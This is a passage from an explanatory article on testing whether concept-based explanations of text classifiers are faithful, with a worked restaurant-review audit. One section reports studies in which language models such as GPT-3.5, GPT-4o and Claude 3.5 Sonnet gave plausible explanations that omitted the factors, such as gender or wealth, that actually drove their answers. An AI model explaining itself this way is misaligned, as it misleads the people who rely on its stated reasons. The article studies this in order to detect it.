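The first two rows come from the 500 test sentences and the other two from repeated splits of all 2,000. When Hazenoot and colleagues gave the probe the same split as the concept vectors, it still scored higher in all twelve comparisons, by 4.3 points on average. The thresholds worked fairly well on the test sentences. Choosing them on those sentences would have raised accuracy by only 1.3 points on average, but it would have raised F1 by 25 points in the worst case.

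On the same test sentences, the probe also beat the models' answers in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 6.1 points. Hazenoot and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information that doesn't appear in the models' responses. If so, an auditor may find a concept in the activations that has no effect on the output. But part of the gap may arise because the probe learned the experts' boundary for the concept from 1,000 labelled sentences, while the model received only a definition.

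The last row of the table poses the biggest problem for an audit, because the embedding model does not contribute to the four language models' answers, yet the concepts can be read from its embeddings about as accurately as from the language models' activations. High accuracy may therefore show only that the sentence contains the information and that any good encoder preserves it. A readout could detect "overpriced" in the restaurant transformer equally well whether or not the transformer uses price to choose a label.

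The accuracy of the concept vectors also depends on the prompt in step 1. It varied by 7 to 9 points across seven prompts for governance, and prompts that defined the concept did better. But adding a question about price to the prompt changes the activations, and the transformer that produced the disputed labels had no such question in its input. The auditor therefore has to record activations from exactly the input that produced the label.

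### Features that get their names later

These concept vectors and probes require labelled examples of every concept. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features, with only a few non-zero weights for any one input. It learns the features by reconstructing the activations, so it needs no labels and its features have no names.

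ClassifSAE, which Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, developed, adapts this method to text classifiers. For an activation h from near the end of the model, the autoencoder computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z contains each feature's activation, and σ keeps only the ten largest values. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, and ĥ is the reconstruction. During training, a linear classifier must reproduce the language model's labels from a small subset of z, which concentrates the features relevant to those labels in that subset. A penalty discourages any feature from being active in more than 10% of the sentences.

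Le Bail and colleagues extracted 20 features per model and compared ClassifSAE with other methods in three ways. They replaced h with a reconstruction from those features and counted how many labels stayed the same. They also set one feature to zero and counted how many labels changed among the sentences where it was active. To measure coherence, they used Jenks breaks to find each feature's active sentences and calculated how similar their embeddings were. A coherence of 0 means the sentences are no more alike than random sentences from the dataset, and 1 means they are one standard deviation more alike.

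The BERT results, averaged over four datasets, include those for independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method from 1994, and HI-Concept, which trains features to have a large effect on the label.

| Method | Same label after reconstruction | Label changes without the feature | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.5% | 2.5% | 0.01 |
| HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 0.18 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.31 |
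| ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 0.45 |

ICA preserves almost every label with features that are barely more coherent than random groups of sentences. This happens because, after the last layer, a binary classifier's label depends on a single direction, u₊ − u₋, so any set of directions that can reproduce that direction preserves every label. A high score in the first column is therefore not evidence that the features mean anything to a person.

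ClassifSAE had the most coherent features on six of the seven language models, but a score of 0.45 is less than half a standard deviation. The measure also relies on sentence embeddings, which handle negation badly, so a feature that is active for both "overpriced" and "not overpriced at all" could be scored as coherent.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, ask how few features are enough. Their method, published in October 2026, starts with a frozen model, a large pool of features from a sparse autoencoder, and a "teacher", an opaque classifier whose outputs guide the selection. It adds one feature per round:

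1. Fit the features selected so far to the teacher's outputs by least squares, and compute the part they leave unexplained.
2. Take the texts with the largest unexplained part and find the tokens that the teacher relies on but the selected features miss.
3. Among the features active on those tokens, add the one that best matches the unexplained part.

Feature selection stops when accuracy is close enough to the teacher's or no longer improves. On AG News, about 94 features, few enough for a person to check, reached an accuracy of 90.36%. A linear probe reached 90.42%, but it used 31,477 features, which is too many to check. On sentences from medical abstracts, 100 features reached 76.0%, while the probe reached 73.6% with 25,893.

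These figures measure accuracy rather than agreement with the teacher. The final classifier learns from the true labels, so it can diverge from a teacher that is often wrong. In one experiment on the medical abstracts, the teacher was a language model that answered directly and got only about 28% right. AnyBottle's classifier got 44% right, so it must have disagreed with the teacher on at least 16% of the texts, counting each class equally. This disagreement makes it a less faithful description of the teacher. An auditor using this method should train the final classifier on the audited model's labels instead.

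Someone still has to name the features, usually by looking at the texts that activate each one most strongly and describing what they have in common. To test descriptions written by a language model, Stammer and colleagues had a second language model use only the description to predict how active the feature would be on new texts. For the AnyBottle features on AG News, the correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 0.47. At that correlation, a description accounts for only about 22% of the variation in a feature's activity.

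A feature's strongest examples can also suggest the wrong name. A feature might respond most to furious complaints about price and more weakly to any dollar amount. Someone who reads only the top examples would call it "overpriced", although it also responds when a reviewer mentions a nine-dollar bargain. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check every proposed name, which is practical for a few dozen features.

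The method also can't select a concept that is missing from the pool, even if the teacher relies on it. If a regulator asks about one forbidden property, such as cuisine, a concept vector built from labelled examples is a better starting point.

### Concept Layers

A replacement changes the model so that its computation passes through the concept scores. CB-LLM does this by training a new model. That model is 98.1% accurate on Yelp and the ordinary transformer is 97.8% accurate, which guarantees only that the two agree on at least 95.9% of reviews. A Concept Layer is a smaller change because it is inserted into an existing model.

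Bidusa and Markovitch cut the transformer in two. They run each concept's name through the first part, scale the resulting vector to length 1, and stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix M. For a review with activation l, the layer computes

s = M l

l′ = M⁺ s

The list s contains the concept scores. Dividing them by the length of l gives cosine similarities. M⁺, the pseudo-inverse of M, turns the scores back into an activation for the second part of the transformer.

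Suppose activations have three coordinates, and the concept vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "overpriced" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "slow service". A review with the activation (2, 1, 2) scores 2 on "overpriced" and 0.6×2 + 0.8×1 = 2 on "slow service". The activation has length 3, so both cosine similarities are 0.67. The reconstruction is (2, 1, 0), which loses the third coordinate because both concept vectors are zero there.

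Bidusa and Markovitch then train the second part to adjust to the loss, using the original model's vectors at each later stage as targets. They call this welding. The first part must stay frozen because any change to it would make the concept vectors outdated.

The reconstruction depends only on the plane that contains the two concept vectors. If "parking" and "parasols" had different vectors in the same plane, the result would still be (2, 1, 0). Agreement with the original model is therefore evidence that the concept vectors preserve the information the later layers use, but not that the vectors are named correctly.

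The experiments used a small sentence encoder with six layers and 384 dimensions. The Concept Layer sat between the fifth and sixth layers and had 100 concepts, so the reconstruction kept at most 100 of the 384 dimensions. A separate classifier, the head, turned the encoder's output into a class. Bidusa and Markovitch tested the changed encoder with a newly trained head and with the original one.

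| | AG News | Yelp | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model: accuracy | 91.63% | 90.78% | 98.25% |
| Concept Layer, new head: accuracy | 91.86% | 90.84% | 98.32% |
| Concept Layer, new head: agreement with original | 95.89% | 94.43% | 98.80% |
| Concept Layer, original head: accuracy | 90.92% | 89.50% | 98.09% |
| Concept Layer, original head: agreement with original | 96.14% | 94.41% | 98.96% |

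With the original head on Yelp, the two accuracies alone guarantee only 80.3% agreement, so 94.41% is good evidence that the new model inherited much of the old one's behaviour. But the formula for fidelity on errors gives

1 − (0.0559 − 0.0128)/(2 × 0.0922) = 0.77

The new model repeats about 77% of the original model's mistakes and 96% of its correct labels. On the other mistakes it gives a different label, so its concept scores can't explain why the original model went wrong.

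If the booking site adopts the new model, the scores determine every later label. But because the scores are continuous, class information can leak through them, as in other bottlenecks. A program chose the concept names from Wikipedia's categories, favouring those whose scores varied most across the texts. The Yelp list includes "Food and drink", "Cuisine" and "Pubs", but also "Potato museums", "Antarctica" and "Veto". Bidusa and Markovitch describe the noise in this list as minimal, which seems to understate it. They also didn't ask people to evaluate the explanations.

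The list has no concept for high prices, so the researchers reduced the score for "Economy" to try to make the model ignore price. They showed three reviews whose classification changed from negative to positive, and each combined some praise with complaints about cost. Three selected examples aren't enough to tell how many reviews without such complaints also changed.

Reducing one score can also alter the activation in unexpected ways when concept vectors overlap. In the three-coordinate example, setting "overpriced" to zero and leaving "slow service" at 2 produces the activation (0, 2.5, 0), which raises the second coordinate from 1 to 2.5. Real reviews may never produce such an activation, so if the label changes, the cause could be the unusual input rather than the missing complaint about price.

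## How to test whether a concept explanation describes the transformer

A surrogate can predict the same label as the transformer but for the wrong reason. Suppose the surrogate is the weighted sum from earlier, which gives the lamb review a total of −0.5 and therefore a 0.62 probability of "negative". The audited transformer gives 0.81, so both label the review negative. The price complaint is one reason for the surrogate's label, because the total would be positive without it.

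The auditor deletes the words about the bill and runs both classifiers again. In this made-up case, the probabilities of "negative" are:

| | Original review | Without the price complaint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 0.62 | 0.33 | −0.29 |
| Transformer | 0.81 | 0.78 | −0.03 |

The surrogate now labels the review positive, while the transformer's output has hardly moved. The original review still counts towards the surrogate's fidelity because both models gave it the same label, but the surrogate misdescribes the transformer. The complaint shifts the surrogate's log-odds, the scale on which it adds up its weights, by 1.20 and the transformer's by 0.18.

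### Measuring the effect of a concept

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, define the causal concept effect for language models that answer multiple-choice questions. It compares the model's answers to a text x with its answers to the same text after one concept C has changed:

effect(x, C) = average over the other values c′ of KL( P(answer | x with c′) ‖ P(answer | x) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For the edited lamb review, the transformer's divergence is

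0.78 × ln(0.78/0.81) + 0.22 × ln(0.22/0.19) ≈ 0.003

and the surrogate's is about 0.17. The ratio is about 60, although the surrogate's probability moved only ten times as far, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. It also has no sign, so it can't show whether the edit made the label more or less likely. Matton and colleagues note that other distances would work too. With only two labels, the change in log-odds is easier to read.

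The test measures the effect for each text separately because an explanation concerns one decision. An average can hide effects that cancel out. If removing the price complaint raised the probability of "negative" by ten percentage points in half of the reviews and lowered it by ten in the other half, the average signed change would be zero.

The definition also holds every other concept in the text fixed, so a restaurant owner can use it to find which complaint produced the label, but not to predict what would happen if the restaurant cut its prices.

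Matton and colleagues tested language models that returned answers without probabilities, so they sampled 50 answers to each version of a question. They reduced the noise with a statistical model that assumes concepts of the same kind, such as those about social identity, have effects of similar size. An auditor whose classifier outputs probabilities needs only one run per version.

### Writing the edited texts

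Matton and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-4o, write the edits. It listed the concepts in each question, their current values and some plausible alternatives. It then rewrote the question, either replacing a concept's value, for example changing "overpriced" to "good value", or removing it so that the reader can't tell what it was. The two edits can have very different effects on the label of a restaurant review, because praise for the prices may push the label towards "positive" even if the complaint had no effect on it.

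GPT-4o's edits were generally good, but Matton and colleagues show four kinds of error:

- **Entangled concepts:** For one medical question, GPT-4o listed the patient's symptoms and the reason for the visit as separate concepts, although both were the same chest pain. Nobody can change one and keep the other.
- **Incomplete edits:** After an edit to hide a patient's gender, the text no longer said "man" but still said "he".
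- **Edits that change too much:** An instruction to swap the races of a Black man and a White woman produced a White woman and a Black man in the opposite roles, so the edit swapped their genders too.
- **Incoherent results:** One edit removed an ultrasound finding from a question that went on to ask about "this adnexal mass".

GPT-4o also checked whether its own edits were coherent. It rarely flagged a bad edit and sometimes rejected a good one, so a person should read every edit that an audit depends on.

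Even a flawless edit changes a review's wording and length, and the transformer may respond to those changes. The auditor therefore also needs a placebo edit, which changes about as many words without touching any concept that should matter, for example by adding a remark about where the diners parked. If placebo edits typically move the probability by two points, the lamb review's three-point change is barely distinguishable from the effect of an irrelevant edit.

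### CEBaB

People wrote the edits in CEBaB, a benchmark of restaurant reviews that Abraham and colleagues published in 2022. Each text is labeled negative, unknown or positive for food, service, ambiance and noise. Editors were told, for example, to change the food from negative to positive or the service from positive to unknown. Each review has eight such possible edits (four aspects with two other values each), and the dataset contains an average of between five and six per original. Five crowdworkers then rated each text from one to five stars.

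The benchmark scores an explanation method by comparing how much it predicts an edit will change a classifier's output with the actual change. For the lamb review, the surrogate predicted a change of 29 points and the transformer's output changed by 3, an error of 26 points.

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) also approximates edits by picking another real review with the desired combination of aspect labels. This takes less work than writing an edit, but the two reviews will also differ in dishes, length and tone, and any of these can change the output.

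CEBaB is useful for checking a test procedure before an audit, but it can't settle the dispute about the lamb review because price isn't one of its four aspects.

### What correlated and unnamed concepts hide

Comparing real reviews can suggest that a concept matters when it has no effect. Suppose a transformer ignores price and responds only to an annoyed tone. It labels 90% of annoyed reviews negative and 10% of the others. If 80% of reviews that complain about price sound annoyed, compared with 30% of the rest, the shares of negative labels are

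with a price complaint: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

without one: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

None of the 40-point difference comes from price. An edit that removes the complaint and keeps the tone would correctly show no effect. But language models tend to write politely. If the rewriting also softened the tone of half the annoyed reviews, the share of negative labels would fall by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the auditor would wrongly attribute this 32-point drop to price.

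Tone was missing from the auditor's list of concepts. *MCCE* (2024) uses CEBaB to study the effect of missing concepts by hiding one or two of the four aspects from the explanation method and measuring the error in its estimates for the others. An auditor can do the same with the restaurant concepts. If the estimated effect of "overpriced" changes a lot when the auditor removes "slow service" from the list, a concept that was never on the list could also be distorting that estimate.

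Two complaints can also hide each other. Suppose further edits to the lamb review give these probabilities of "negative" from the transformer:

| Version | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 |
| Without the price complaint | 0.78 |
| Without the wait | 0.77 |
| Without both | 0.24 |

Either complaint alone is enough for a negative label, so an auditor who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. But once the wait complaint is gone, removing the price complaint shifts the prediction by 53 points. The surrogate would still be wrong about the original review, but it would also be wrong to say that the transformer ignores price. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once. Ten concepts have 1,024 combinations, so it makes sense to start with pairs that often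 occur together.

### Convincing reasons and actual reasons

If the audited model is a language model, the auditor could ask it for its reasons. Matton and colleagues scored the faithfulness of such explanations as the correlation between each concept's measured effect and how often the explanations included it as a reason.

In an introductory example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job 100 times and preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the other applicant, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, traits and age, but never gender.

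The main tests used 30 questions about social bias and 30 medical exam questions. The table gives the correlations, with 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, and developers have since replaced all of them. The individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks which of them is incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined. Its explanations always referred to the men's tasks, which had an effect of only 0.03, and never to their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the question left out their wealth, GPT-4o frequently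 chose the man who was asking for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model decline such questions when they mention social groups, and that its explanations obscure this.

In a medical case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always cited the patient's vital signs (effect 0.07) and never her mental status on arrival (effect 0.32). A reader who didn't know the measured effects would have no reason to object, because doctors do look at vital signs.

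These explanations are plausible but not faithful, and human ratings such as those for CB-LLM don't measure the difference. If somebody replaced the transformer with another that gave the same labels for different reasons, people who saw only the reviews and the explanations would give the same ratings. People can also give a faithful explanation a low rating because it sounds absurd. For example, "Negative because the review contains a dollar sign" may be what the transformer has learned.

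One weakness of using the faithfulness score to test surrogates is that correlation ignores scale. A surrogate that overstated every effect sixfold, as the one in the lamb example did for price, would still score 1. The auditor should also compare the sizes of the effects.

### Switching concepts off inside the model

With access to a model's internals, the auditor can change a concept value there and leave the text alone. The Gated Concept Adapters of Ranjbar and colleagues are built for this. They attach to a pretrained transformer and work in five steps:

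1. At each selected layer, a small network converts every token's vector into a list of concept values.
2. A gate multiplies each value by a number between 0 and 1, so a concept can be active for one token and nearly off for the next.
3. A weighted average over the tokens gives one list of concept values per layer.
4. For each label, another weighted average combines the lists from the different layers.
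5. A linear layer turns the combined list into the label's score.

The transformer's layers still pass their full vectors to one another, so its internal processing isn't limited to concepts. Only the final prediction has to go through them. Before the constant, a label's score is the sum of the products

layer weight × concept value × class weight

With made-up values of 0.5, 0.8 and 2.0, a concept adds 0.8 to the score. Extra terms in the training loss penalize duplicate concepts and the use of many concepts at once.

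Ranjbar and colleagues tested the design on online comments, with ModernBERT as the transformer. For the main label, toxic or not, F1 was 0.708 with the adapters and 0.716 for an ordinary fine-tuned ModernBERT. Averaged over six labels, the two scores were 0.579 and 0.594. The gap was larger for 28 emotion labels, where F1 was 0.459 with the adapters and 0.523 for an ordinary RoBERTa.

The ablation test set the concept values that contributed most to a label to zero and recomputed the label's probability. As a control, it also set the same number of randomly chosen values to zero. The toxicity figures come from comments that the model had labelled correctly.

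| Task and model | Drop after targeted removal | Drop after random removal |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic or not, with adapters | 0.347 | 0.003 |
| Average over six toxicity labels, with adapters | 0.235 | 0.0001 |
| Emotions, with adapters | 0.283 | 0.001 |
| Emotions, one bottleneck trained without the concept terms | 0.488 | 0.008 |

Most of the large gap between targeted and random removal follows from the test's design. The targeted test removes the largest positive terms of a sum, which will nearly always lower the total. In the toxicity model, only about 22 concept values per comment are noticeably active, and ten of them account for about 96% of all activity, so random removal mostly zeroes values that were already close to zero. A harder control would remove values that are as active as the targeted ones but contribute little to the label.

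A large gap isn't evidence of meaningful concepts, as the last row shows. The model with the largest drop on emotions wasn't trained to make its concepts distinct or coherent. Ranjbar and colleagues say that the test "does not prove that every dimension is a clean semantic concept". The test also doesn't show that human-readable concepts account for the whole prediction.

The concepts got their names only after training. Two language models proposed names from the phrases that activated each concept most, and a third chose between the proposed names. Three automated checks then compared the names of 100 toxicity concepts with the evidence for them, and 62 names were fully accepted by at least two checks. In the news model, one concept called "Politics" responded mainly to sports phrases such as "Champions League" and "Manchester United". If removing that concept lowered a label's probability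 a lot, an auditor relying on the name would attribute the change to politics.

The ablations also test the model with the adapters, so they are only indirect evidence about the ordinary ModernBERT. One variant comes closer to an audit because it freezes a transformer already fine-tuned for the task and trains only the concept part. Its F1 on emotions was 0.509, close to the ordinary model's 0.523, but models with similar scores can still assign different labels or have different reasons for them.

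Researchers can edit the input text to check whether an internal change had the intended result. Ranjbar and colleagues trained a small set of multipliers on the concept values to make the toxicity model less sensitive to mentions of identity groups. They then swapped the identity terms in comments and measured how far the "toxic" score moved. The average shift fell from 0.45 to 0.24. The multipliers also made the model worse at ranking toxic comments that mention such groups above harmless comments that don't.

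### Why deletion and complex surrogates can mislead

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests altogether. Their evidence comes from image models, but both objections also apply to concept scores for text. First, setting a score to zero may not remove the concept. If reviews that never mention money get about 0.20 on "overpriced", a score of zero is unusual and doesn't mean "no complaint". Second, the altered activations may be unlike any that real inputs produce, as when an auditor changes one score in a Concept Layer. Rewriting the review coherently largely avoids the second problem because the model receives ordinary text.

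They also object to complex surrogates. Some methods show the user a short list of concepts and importance figures, but measure faithfulness by reconstructing the network's full activation from the concept scores and running the rest of the network on it. A reader can't repeat that calculation, and it ignores the importance figures in the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja's measure, SURF, uses only what the explanation provides:

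predicted score of a class = Σ (importance of the concept for that class × concept score)

SURF compares these predictions with the network's outputs for all classes, both as raw scores and as probabilities. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences and ranges from 0, for a perfect match, to 1. For the lamb review, it is half of 0.19 + 0.19, or 0.19. After the edit, it is 0.45.

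Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations of known quality. They started with the weights of the network's final layer, which are a perfect explanation because that layer is linear. They then randomised the importance figures, and after that the concept vectors too. The ICE and ConceptSHAP columns cover two earlier measures and show the share of images on which each measure's surrogate chose the same class as the network.

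| Explanation | ICE measure | ConceptSHAP measure | SURF probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 0.000 |
| Random importance figures | 100% | 9.0% | 0.862 |
| Everything random | 3.3% | 97.6% | 0.883 |

ICE's measure doesn't use the importance figures, so it can't detect that they are random. ConceptSHAP's surrogate trains about a million parameters of its own and did far better with random vectors than with the perfect explanation, so its score is a poor measure of the explanation.

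They then used SURF on seven methods that find concepts without labels, with five concepts per class. These are the results for photographs of objects:

| Method | Same class as the network | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |

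Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful. They set no cut-off, so whether 0.195 counts as a failure is a matter of judgement. The difference between the columns is more useful. ICE reproduces almost every label but gets the probabilities badly wrong, so an auditor should compare both.

SURF applies only to a network's final layer. It also can't separate price complaints from dollar amounts if the two always occur together, because that requires editing the inputs, and SURF uses them unedited.

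### When the concept labels are wrong

The quality of a concept vector inside the transformer is limited by the quality of its labels, which auditors often get from a keyword list or another model. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied how much wrong labels matter, again with images, in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their models keep a trained network, the backbone, frozen and add a layer that computes concept scores from its features. They call this layer "faithful" if it recovers the true concepts. This is narrower than describing the backbone's decisions, because a layer can detect "overpriced" perfectly even if the transformer never uses that concept to decide.

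They show that wrong labels can still produce a faithful layer if, for every feature of the backbone,

average of (assigned label − true label) × feature = 0

Suppose one feature is 1 when a review contains a dollar amount and 0 otherwise. If a program marks every review with a dollar amount as "overpriced", all its errors are false positives, and they occur only where the feature is 1. The average is then above zero, and the layer learns to detect dollar amounts. If false positives and false negatives are equally common both with and without a dollar amount, the errors cancel out and the average is zero.

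The result assumes that the concept layer is linear in the features, that the training loss matches the layer's output (such as cross-entropy for yes-or-no concepts), and that training finds the best fit. It also applies to the average over all inputs from the task, which may differ from the average over a small labelled sample.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on synthetic images of coloured and textured shapes, for which they knew the true concepts. They measured class accuracy twice, first with a rule fitted to the concept scores and then with the correct rule for deriving classes from concepts. Guessing would give about 3% accuracy.

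| Concept labels for training | Concepts correct | Classes correct, fitted rule | Classes correct, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels on very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| A quarter wrong at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| From CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| From DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| From Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The last three sources concern pretrained vision models. The fitted rule hides every failure, partly because it can exploit leakage. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a classifier can reconstruct the backbone's activations exactly from scores on enough random concept vectors. If the activations vary in only 20 independent directions, 20 random scores are enough, and a surrogate built on them could reach 100% fidelity even though the concepts are meaningless.

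The random errors in the third row don't strictly meet the condition. Flipping labels turns yes into no where the concept is present and no into yes where it is absent, so the errors are related to any feature that tracks the concept. The answers stay the same because the flips are symmetric. The best-fitting probability for a clear case moves from 1 to 0.75 or from 0 to 0.25, which is still on the correct side of 0.5. If the labels instead randomly missed 60% of complaints and contained no false alarms, the probability for a clear complaint would fall to 0.40, and the concept test would answer "no".

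The correlation between label errors and features may also not be a reliable way to choose a labeller. Grounding DINO had the lowest correlation (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), but its labels led to the worst result with the true rule.

A second check seems more useful because it needs no concept labels for the new data. If the auditor learned "overpriced" from city restaurants and wants to apply it to beach resorts, they can train a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups using the transformer's features. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the estimated difference between the groups is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 1.6 when it is wrong 10% of the time. In the image tests, this estimate correlated above 0.9 with the increase in concept errors on new data. The method assumes that the concept means the same thing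 in both groups.

### A test procedure for auditors

The cheap checks come first, since a failure there can save the work of writing edits.

1. **Write down the claim.** "Complaints about price make this transformer more likely to label a review negative" is testable. Fix the model version, the concept definition, the thresholds and the smallest effect that would count before looking at any results.
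2. **Check the concept test against people.** Use reviews from the disputed population, including denials and reported opinions. Also fit the combining rule on human concept answers and apply it to the machine's answers. A sharp fall in accuracy suggests that the concepts don't match their names.
3. **Compare probabilities.** Measure the surrogate's average probability error, and report it separately for the transformer's mistakes. Then shuffle the weights. If the error hardly changes, the comparison can't tell a good explanation from a bad one.
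4. **Write the edits.** For each sampled review with a price complaint, write one version without it, one with praise for the prices and one with a placebo edit. Add some reviews that mention prices without complaining. A second person, who hasn't seen the transformer's outputs, should reject any edit that changes another concept or the tone.
5. **Run every version through both models.** Compare the changes in log-odds, review by review, and check whether the price edits move the transformer more than the placebo edits do. If the difference between the two edits has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, 100 reviews put the average within about 3 points.
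6. **Edit pairs of concepts.** Remove price and slow service together wherever both occur, so that one complaint can't hide the effect of the other.
7. **Look for missing concepts.** Read the reviews on which the surrogate predicted the change worst, propose a concept that could explain the difference, and test it with edits to new reviews.
8. **Intervene inside the transformer if its weights are available.** Compare the targeted change with changes of the same size to equally active values, and use the edited reviews to check that the internal change affects the intended concept.
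9. **Report the failures along with the average.** If the transformer moves by 3 points where the surrogate predicted 29, withdraw the price explanation for that review, even if the surrogate's fidelity is 95%.
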